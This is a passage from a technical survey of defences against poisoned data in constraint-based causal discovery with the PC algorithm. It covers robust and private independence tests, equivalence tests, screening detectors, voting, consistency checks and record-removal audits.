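Lowering ε allows a less strict significance level but adds more noise. For r = 25 and α = 5%, an ε of 1 would require a level of about 7 × 10⁻¹³, so the test would need more than a trillion shuffles to reject. An ε of 0.16, which follows from Schrab and Kim's theory, gives a more manageable level of 0.09%. But the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.007 for the sign product, compared with 0.01 for the sampling error. Two analysts with the same data could also get different results, because each draws new noise.

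In theory the private test reaches the same rate as the robust one when the analyst chooses ε in this way. Schrab and Kim compared them in two experiments on independence, with 500 shuffles per test and 200 repetitions:

- In the first, each of 2,000 records contained two independent Gaussian vectors with 50 coordinates. A corrupted record held two nearly identical vectors centred far away, at +1,000 or −1,000. The budgets were 25, 50 and 100.
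- In the second, each of 3,000 records contained two unrelated film reviews, represented by counts of 3,330 words. A corrupted record held two nearly identical sets of simulated counts, and in half of these records the counts were shifted upward. The budgets were 25, 50 and 75.

Without corruption, every test's rejection rate stayed within the 5% level. Once some records were corrupted, the ordinary HSIC test rejected independence every time, while both robust tests rejected it at most 5% of the time as long as the number of corrupted records was within the budget. Beyond the budget, the rejection rate of Schrab and Kim's test rose quickly to 100%, though sometimes only well past the budget. The private test's rate rose slowly.

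The corrupted records in these experiments were far cruder than an attacker would choose, so the support for the false-rejection guarantee comes from the proof. The experiments are more informative about power, which was clearly lower for the private test. Neither experiment involved a causal graph.

### Hidden dependences

The robust threshold limits how often r corrupted records can make independent variables look dependent, but it doesn't guarantee that they can't hide a real dependence. PC deletes an edge whenever a test fails to reject independence, so a higher threshold makes it easier for an attacker to delete an edge by hiding a dependence. The table shows how many of the 10,000 records an attacker has to replace to flip the result of the sign-product test, assuming the honest sample matches the true distribution.

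| Budget r | Replacements to create a false dependence | Replacements to hide a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 98 | about 221 |
| 25 | about 198 | about 121 |
| 50 | about 298 | about 21 |

The two numbers again have a constant sum, so in this respect the budget acts like a smaller α. At a budget of 50, an attacker needs to replace only 21 records to hide the correlation. An analyst who put this threshold into PC and changed nothing else would protect against false edges but make true ones easier to remove.

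The remedy is to delete an edge only when there is positive evidence that the dependence is small. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the association is at least as large as a chosen tolerance, and rejecting it means the variables are independent for practical purposes. Malinsky (2024) proposes using such tests in constraint-based algorithms in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection*. He argues that when researchers use the graph to choose which variables to adjust for, they should control the probability of wrongly removing edges and prefer dense graphs to sparse ones. A wrongly deleted edge can lead them to leave out a confounder, which biases the estimated effect.

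Malinsky's argument doesn't depend on an adversary, but a corruption budget is easy to add. Combining his inverted test with the robust threshold gives three possible results. If the tolerance is a correlation of 0.05, the expected sign product is 0.032. The analyst subtracts 1.645 × 0.01 to allow for sampling error at the 5% level and another 0.005 to allow for 25 replaced records, which leaves a threshold of about 0.010.

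- Above 0.040, the test finds the variables dependent.
- Below 0.010, it finds them independent within the tolerance.
- In between, it leaves the question undecided, and PC keeps the edge.

| True correlation | Dependent | Independent within tolerance | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 0% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 99% | nearly 0% | 1% |

These chances assume that nobody has changed any records. If an attacker replaces 25 records, a pair of variables with a correlation of 0.05 still has at most a 5% chance of being judged independent.

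The combined rule also makes it harder to reverse the arrow in the chain by hiding the correlation of 0.09 between X and Z. With sign products, the attacker has to replace about 189 records at the ordinary threshold and about 89 at the robust one. If PC requires evidence of independence before it deletes the line, the attacker has to replace about 235.

This protection can leave extra edges in the graph. In this example, nearly a third of the truly independent pairs are undecided, so PC keeps their edges unless a later test removes them. The extra edges can also hide colliders. Small samples make the problem worse. With 500 records, sampling error alone rules out a finding of independence at any tolerance below about 0.12.

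In very large samples the rule has the opposite weakness and can miss weak dependence. With a million records and the same tolerance and budget, it deletes the edge between variables whose correlation is 0.04, although an ordinary test would easily detect their dependence. A tolerance also does not help when two effects nearly cancel. In the earlier example, a test with a tolerance of 0.05 would treat X and Z as independent, because their overall correlation was 0.045.

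Which error to control therefore depends on how the researcher will use the graph. Li and Wang make a similar point about honest data. Researchers who have money to study only a few candidate genes will want few false connections, while those screening for a treatable cancer will worry more about misses. When someone may have corrupted the data, the researcher also has to consider which false conclusion that person would have a reason to produce.

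### The missing conditional test

Schrab and Kim's independence test covers only pairs tested without a conditioning set, as in PC's first round. Their proof requires that shuffling the honest data doesn't change their distribution when the null hypothesis is true. A null hypothesis of conditional independence doesn't meet this requirement. If Z influences both X and Y, shuffling Y among all the records also destroys the relation between Y and Z, which changes the distribution even if X and Y are independent given Z.

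A local permutation avoids this by shuffling Y only among records with the same or nearly the same value of Z. If Z has a few categories, the shuffles are exact. Schrab and Kim's proof then carries over as long as the adversary can't change Z, because every record stays in its group. If the adversary can change Z, a replaced record may move to a different group. The honest and corrupted datasets then have different sets of allowed shuffles, and the proof would need an additional argument.

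The choice of statistic also matters more here. Averaging the sign products over all records keeps Δ at 4/n, but opposite dependences in different groups can cancel. If the analyst instead takes the largest average among 32 groups of about 312 records, as with five yes-or-no conditioning variables, one replaced record can move the statistic by 4/312. A budget of 25 then adds 0.64 to the threshold, so the test can usually detect only correlations of about 0.95 or more within a group.

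When Z is continuous, the records in a group have similar but not identical values of Z, and the remaining variation can create a false dependence between X and Y. Suppose, as before, that Z explains 75% of the variance of both X and Y, which are independent given Z. Groups half a standard deviation wide leave a correlation of about 0.06 between X and Y within each group, three times the detection limit for 10,000 records. Groups a fifth of a standard deviation wide leave about 0.01, and a test at the 5% level then falsely rejects independence about 17% of the time. Narrower groups reduce the false dependence but contain fewer records. With three continuous conditioning variables, cutting each into 30 intervals gives 27,000 groups for 10,000 records.

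The Shah–Peters theorem implies that a conditional independence test must make some assumption about how X and Y vary with Z when Z is continuous. A robust test would also have to allow forged records to violate that assumption, while still requiring it to hold for the honest ones.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test that offers a guarantee against arbitrarily corrupted records, handles continuous conditioning variables, and has been tried inside PC. The nearest work solves parts of the problem. Averin and colleagues list shrinkage, permutation strategies and combining several tests as ways to make conditional tests more robust, but they mean robust to the tests' ordinary limitations. *PAIR-CI* (2026) is a conditional test designed for PC on incomplete data, so it handles missing values but not forged ones.

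*Testing independence in contamination models* (Lopez, Milhaud and Vandekerkhove, 2026) addresses a problem closer to corrupted data, which is how to test whether two variables are independent within one population when records from another are mixed in. An ordinary test can wrongly find dependence even if the variables are independent in both populations. For example, if 1% of the records come from a population whose averages are three standard deviations higher on both variables, the mixture has a correlation of about 0.08. The new test estimates the other population's share of the records and subtracts its contribution. But the analyst must know that population's distribution exactly, which an attacker is unlikely to reveal, and the test covers only unconditional independence.

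*Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) gives a more general method. Its tests control false rejections when an adversary corrupts a known share of the data, even if the null hypothesis allows many distributions, as conditional independence does. The tests use e-values, which are nonnegative measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. In that case, an e-value reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, so rejecting at 20 or above gives a test at the 5% level.

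The idea behind their robustness goes back to Huber. A standard test computes how much more probable each record is under the alternative than under the null, then multiplies these ratios together. One planted record with a ratio near zero or infinity can ruin the product, so Huber limited every ratio to a fixed range. Saha and Ramdas extend this to broader hypotheses and allow the adversary to choose each corruption after seeing the earlier records.

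The Shah–Peters theorem applies to this framework too, so an analyst would have to restrict the null hypothesis to a smaller class, such as Gaussian distributions. Someone would then have to work out the test for that class and find out how much power remains.

Private tests may offer a shorter path to conditional independence tests that tolerate corrupted records, because the argument that makes private tests robust applies to any private test with valid false-rejection control. Kim and Schrab cite a private conditional independence test that Kalemaj and colleagues published in 2024. To tolerate 25 corrupted records at ε = 0.16, however, that test would have to keep its false-rejection rate below 0.09%. Tests that rely on large-sample approximations are often least accurate at such small probabilities, and the noise added for privacy would further weaken conditional tests that already have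 little power.

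## Checking the data and cross-checking the tests

Some defences leave the independence test unchanged. An analyst can screen new records before using them, compare results from different parts of the data, or look for contradictions among the test results. These checks work with any test, including the conditional tests that still lack a robust threshold.

### Screening new records

Alsuwat and colleagues built their 2019 detector to catch attacks like those they had carried out on the Chest Clinic network. The analyst needs a dataset that someone has already checked, and the graph that PC learns from it. Each new batch of records then passes through two layers:

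1. PC learns a second graph from the old and new records together. The detector adds between 2 and 8 points for every edge that has appeared, disappeared or changed direction. If the total is above zero, the analyst sets the whole batch aside for inspection.
2. If the graph hasn't changed, the detector gives each new record a conflict score. The analyst sets aside the records with positive scores and adds the rest to the checked dataset.

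For a record with the values v₁ to vₙ, the score is

conflict = log₂ [P(v₁) · P(v₂) · … · P(vₙ) / P(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)]

where all the probabilities come from the trusted model. The score is positive if the model makes this combination of values less probable than it would be if the variables were unrelated.

This example uses only smoking and lung cancer. In the network, half of the patients smoke. Lung cancer affects 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers, so 5.5% of all patients have it.

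| Patient | Probability in the model | Probability if unrelated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker with lung cancer | 0.050 | 0.0275 | −0.86 |
| Smoker without lung cancer | 0.450 | 0.4725 | 0.07 |
| Non-smoker with lung cancer | 0.005 | 0.0275 | 2.46 |
| Non-smoker without lung cancer | 0.495 | 0.4725 | −0.07 |

The rare non-smoker with lung cancer gets the highest score, as desired. But smokers without lung cancer, who make up 45% of honest patients, also score above zero. With all eight variables and the network's usual probabilities, about 15% of honest patients score above zero, or about 300 in a batch of 2,000.

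The first layer caught the attacks that arrived in one batch. It does so by design, because every successful attack changes the graph. It missed the attacks spread over four batches. The second layer found conflicting records in those batches, and Alsuwat and colleagues report more than 200 experiments on such slow attacks. However, their discussion gives no false-alarm rate, and an honest batch would also contain many conflicting records. Finding some in a poisoned batch is therefore weak evidence that the score detects forgeries.

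The score can also miss forged records. A forged smoker who has dyspnoea but no other condition scores about 2.5, so the analyst would set that record aside. But an attacker who wants a false edge between visiting Asia and the combined variable for tuberculosis or lung cancer could forge a patient who has visited Asia, smokes, and has lung cancer, bronchitis, an abnormal X-ray and dyspnoea. The analyst would keep this record, which scores about −9.4 because the illnesses and the X-ray fit together so well that they outweigh the unusual link with the visit.

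Honest data can trigger the first layer. If two variables are independent and the analyst adds 2,000 honest records to 12,000 checked ones, the result of their independence test changes about 3.5% of the time. If 20 possible edges each depended on one such test, an honest batch would change the graph about half the time. The true rate is probably lower, since PC often has several chances to delete an edge.

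The causes themselves may also change over time. *Modeling Concept Drift in the Context of Discrete Bayesian Networks* (Alsuwat, Alsuwat and colleagues, 2019) uses hidden variables to track genuine changes of this kind. But *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection Under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* points out that drift detectors assume a real change in the source, whereas an attacker can inject false data that imitates one. The 2019 detector leaves this distinction to the person inspecting the records, and the paper lists it as future work.

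The later detector from Alzahrani and colleagues also places a hidden variable between each pair of variables. It tracks how precisely the data determine the link, measured by the peak of a Beta distribution. Going from 12,000 to 20,000 unpoisoned records raises this peak by about 29%, so the comparison has to allow for sample size. The method also assumes that at most 5% of the data are poisoned, and it too needs a checked dataset to start from. Someone who has downloaded a single dataset from a public repository has nothing to compare it with. Even a clean starting dataset can produce a wrong graph, as it did when PC was run on the group's own unpoisoned data.

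### Using the origin of the records

An analyst who can't recognise forged records may still know where each record came from. Cryptographic signatures expose forgeries made after signing, but they don't stop a dishonest source from signing false values or a supplier from omitting true ones, as in adversarial missingness. If each source numbered its records and signed the total when collecting them, the analyst could at least see that some were missing.

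Knowing the sources also allows a simple check. Suppose 20 hospitals each supply 500 of 10,000 records, and at most one of them is dishonest. The analyst runs the test 20 times, leaving out a different hospital each time, and rejects independence only if all 20 runs do. At least one run contains only honest records, so the false-rejection rate can't exceed α, even if the dishonest hospital invented all of its records.

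The combined rule loses little power. For idealised Gaussian data, it detects a correlation of 0.05 about 99% of the time. It detects a correlation of 0.03 about 71% of the time, compared with 85% for a single ordinary test. The general threshold for 500 corrupted records lost far more power, since a correlation usually had to exceed 0.61 to pass it. That threshold must allow for any 500 records being bad, whereas here the analyst knows that the bad records all belong to a single group out of 20.

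The rule doesn't stop the dishonest hospital from hiding a real dependence, because a single run that accepts independence is enough to delete the edge. To guard against this, the analyst can treat an edge as undecided whenever the runs disagree. If the dependence appears only when one hospital is left out, the analyst also knows whose records to inspect, though that hospital may be honest and simply treat different patients. Allowing for two dishonest hospitals takes 190 runs, one for each pair.

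### Letting parts of the data vote

If nobody knows which records belong together, the analyst can split the data into m parts, run the same test on each, and take a vote. The analyst has to assign each record to a part by a fixed rule that ignores the other records, so that a bad record affects only one part. Then k bad records can change at most k votes.

Alsuwat and colleagues planned a different kind of vote, among several learning algorithms. This vote gives no such guarantee, because all the algorithms would use the same bad records.

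Weak dependences are hard to detect in small parts of the data. The table gives calculations for 10,000 Gaussian records, using Fisher's test at the 5% level and keeping an edge in the graph if the test rejects independence in more than half of the parts. The last column assumes that the planted values are three standard deviations from the mean and that the correlation among honest records is exactly zero in each part.

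| Parts | Records in each | Chance that one part detects a correlation of 0.1 | Chance that the vote keeps this edge | Planted records needed for a false edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 23 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 99% | nearly 100% | 33 |
| 25 | 400 | 52% | 56% | 65 |
| 100 | 100 | 17% | nearly 0% | 153 |

With 100 parts, the vote erases a real edge that a single test on all the data would almost never miss.

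The analyst can recover some power by comparing the number of votes against independence with the number expected by chance. Among 100 parts, about 5 reject independence by chance, and 10 or more do so about 3% of the time. A rule that requires 10 votes detects the correlation of 0.1 about 97% of the time. The analyst has to require one more vote for each bad record the rule allows for. The rule still detects the correlation about 72% of the time when it allows for 5 bad records, but almost never when it allows for 25. The sign-product test with a threshold fitted to 25 replaced records would nearly always detect it.

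A robust threshold is the better choice for a marginal test. Voting does not require a limit on how far one record can move the statistic, so it also works for conditional tests with continuous conditioning variables, as long as the test is valid within each part of the data. But conditional tests lose power quickly in small samples, so the analyst would need a very large dataset.

A majority vote on the arrows of finished graphs, instead of on single tests, can also produce a cycle. Suppose three parts of the data give the graphs A → B → C, B → C → A and C → A → B. Each of the arrows A → B, B → C and C → A appears in two of the three graphs, so the vote keeps all three.

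### Contradictions among the results

PC often runs more tests than it needs to draw the graph, and the results may disagree with the graph it returns. Faltenbacher and colleagues measure this with a coherency score, the share of PC's tests whose results match what the output graph implies. A test matches if it finds independence where the graph d-separates the two variables, or dependence where it doesn't. A score of 1 means that no test result contradicts the graph.

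On the dataset of 392 cars, PC returned a graph without any conflicting arrowheads, so nothing in the output looked wrong. But the graph's score was 0.917, meaning that about one test in twelve contradicted it. In simulations with 10,400 random graphs of 4 to 9 variables, graphs with lower scores were on average further from the truth. The check is fast because it needs no new tests. Scoring all the simulated graphs took about 8 minutes, while learning them took 24 hours.

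Faltenbacher and colleagues suggest calculating the score on growing subsets of the data. If PC's assumptions hold, the score approaches 1 as the sample grows. In their example of two effects that cancel exactly, the score stayed near 0.88 as the sample grew from 100 to 10,000 records. A persistently low score therefore points to a violated assumption rather than too little data, though it doesn't show which one.

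The score is not very informative when nearly every pair of variables is dependent. PC then joins almost every pair, and a graph with all possible edges implies no independences that a test could contradict. If an attacker planted enough records with extreme values on every variable at once, PC would return this complete graph with a perfect score.

*Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) looks for contradictions between graphs by running the same algorithm on all the variables and on several subsets, then checking whether the graphs could all come from one causal system. In one of its examples, PC infers X → Y when run on X, Y and Z₁, but Y → X when run on X, Y and Z₂, so at least one of these results must be wrong.

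Faller and colleagues measure how often the graphs imply different causal effects for the same pair. They tested the measure on 100 simulated datasets with an algorithm called RCD, which allows for hidden common causes. Its partial correlation with the number of errors in the graph was 0.52, adjusting for the density of the true graph. When used to choose between two settings of RCD, the measure picked the more accurate graph for 68% of the datasets and the less accurate one for 28%. They give no cut-off for when a graph is good enough.

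Eulig and colleagues address the missing cut-off by comparing a graph with random versions of itself. They count how many of the graph's implied independences are contradicted by the data, shuffle the variable names on the graph, and count again. If few of the shuffled graphs do as well as the original, the data give no reason to reject it. But Faltenbacher and colleagues note that a graph learned from the same data has already used many of these tests, so only the unused ones can count against it. The method is better suited to a graph from an expert or a trusted dataset. Even then, a graph with one forged edge would do much better than a random one.

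Wei and colleagues use the results to build a different graph instead of checking a finished one. Their method, QACD, treats each finding of independence as an argument against an edge, with a strength that depends on the p-value:

1. It tests every pair given every set of up to three other variables. The pair becomes a candidate edge if any p-value is below 0.05.
2. For each pair it takes the largest p-value, p, and gives the argument against the edge the strength (p − 0.05)/0.95, or zero if p is below 0.05.
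3. Each candidate edge starts with a score of 1. In each of 20 rounds, the method multiplies the score by 1 minus half the strength of the argument.
4. If X and Y appear independent but a third variable W, outside the conditioning set, has edges to both, the argument also lowers the scores of X – W and W – Y.
5. It keeps the edges that still score at least 0.05, and then orients them as PC does.

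Without step 4, the method deletes an edge once the largest p-value exceeds about 0.31, whereas PC deletes it above 0.05. In effect, the method requires stronger evidence than PC before it accepts independence, as Malinsky recommends. Findings of dependence add nothing to a candidate's score. Scores can only fall, so no later test can restore an edge, although Wei and colleagues present the method as a way of revising earlier decisions.

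The paper compares the method with PC-stable and other methods on eight standard networks, using 5,000 honest records and 50 repetitions. On HAILFINDER (56 variables), the method's F1 score for the skeleton was 0.72, compared with 0.55 for PC-stable. On Chest Clinic it scored 0.92, compared with 0.87 for PC-stable and 0.93 for the majority-vote version of PC. On INSURANCE (27 variables) it scored 0.74, but the size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives PC's score with 5,000 records as 0.67 in one comparison and 0.73 in another.

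The higher cut-off makes it harder for planted records to reverse an arrow but easier for them to add a false edge. In the chain X → Y → Z with 10,000 records, the 77 planted records that made PC reverse an arrow raise the largest p-value for X and Z only to about 0.052, so QACD would keep the edge X – Z and not report the false collider. With about 90 planted records, it would delete the edge and reverse the arrow, as PC does. Adding a false edge X – Z would take only about 11 planted records, compared with 21 for PC.

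Other methods search for the graph that contradicts the fewest test results. According to Faltenbacher and colleagues, one such method takes up to half an hour for seven variables and often several hours for eight. Some methods instead rank the tests by p-value, a rough measure of reliability, to decide which conflicting results to ignore. An attacker who can choose the p-value of a forged independence can exploit that ranking too.

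The experiments with the coherency score, the subset comparison and QACD used honest data, so they did not include an attacker who keeps the results consistent. The 77-record attack passes the coherency check on three variables. Adding variables should make it harder for an attacker to keep the results consistent, but sometimes this takes little extra work.

Suppose Z also affects a fourth variable W, again with a correlation of 0.3. In each planted record with Z = −3, the attacker sets W to −0.9, the value that Z would usually produce. This lowers the test statistic for X and W from 2.7 to 0.6, so the pair appears independent, as the false collider requires. PC returns X → Y ← Z – W, and every test it ran agrees with this graph. Running PC on each set of three variables also gives graphs that fit a single causal system, X → Y ← Z ← W, so the subset comparison would not reveal the attack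 either.

### How many records a conclusion depends on

An analyst who can't tell whether the data are clean can still report the smallest number of records whose removal would change a conclusion. Earlier work did this for regression results. *Stress-Testing Causal Claims via Cardinality Repairs* (Gabbay, Guan and colleagues, 2025) does it for estimates of causal effects, using a system called SubCure.

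The user gives SubCure a treatment, an outcome, the variables to adjust for and a target range for the effect. It then looks for the smallest set of records whose removal moves the estimate into that range. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. SubCure therefore scores a sample of records by their influence on the estimate, removes the most influential one, and repeats, updating the scores every few steps.

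| Dataset | Estimated effect | After removal | Records removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.13 | 0.006 | 42 (4.2%) |
| Twins, effect of being heavier on infant death | −1.6 points | −0.09 points | 270 (1.1%) |
| Stack Overflow survey | about $13,200 | about $8,300 | 67 (0.14%) |
| US census survey, effect of having no disability on wages | $8,774 | $11,512 | 8,400 (0.7%) |

These numbers are upper bounds, because a better search might find smaller sets. For the twins, an older tool brought the effect close to zero by removing only 180 records.

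The influential records did not look unusual. When Gabbay and colleagues ran two standard outlier detectors, removing the flagged records barely changed the estimates. Screening for outliers would therefore miss many of the records that affect the estimates most, even in data nobody has tampered with.

SubCure takes the variables to adjust for as given and doesn't learn a graph. SCODED, an earlier system included in SubCure's comparisons, is closer to what PC needs because it finds the records that most strongly violate a given independence or dependence. It ranks those records but doesn't search for the smallest set that would change the result.

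To audit an edge in a causal graph, an analyst could search for the smallest set of records whose removal makes any one of its tests accept independence. For a missing edge, the removal must make every test of that pair of variables reject independence. The analyst could use Konrad and Kuschnig's exact method for regression slopes to search for the records in each linear test. The analyst would then rerun PC without those records, since one changed result can alter arrows elsewhere in the graph.

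For the chain X → Y → Z with correlations of 0.3 along the arrows and 10,000 Gaussian records, approximate calculations give these numbers:

| Conclusion from the honest data | Removals that overturn it | Planted records that overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| X and Z share no edge | about 40 | 21 |
| Y is not a collider | about 200 | 77 |
| Y and Z share an edge | about 1,100 | 278 |

Such a table would show that the edge between Y and Z is fairly secure, while the missing edge between X and Z depends on 0.4% of the records. The count of removals overstates how well each conclusion would withstand forged records, here by a factor of two to four.

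The audit would detect some attacks, because an attacker who plants only as many records as necessary leaves the test statistic very close to the threshold. In the 77-record attack, removing a single planted record makes the test detect the dependence between X and Z again, which restores the correct graph. Planting a few more records would make the false independence result more robust to removals, but planting too many would create a negative correlation that the test detects.

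Genuine independences have the same weakness, since removing about 40 records is enough to overturn one. An analyst who trusted only conclusions that survive removing 1% of the records would have to reject every finding of independence in a sample of 10,000. PC would then delete no edges and orient no colliders.
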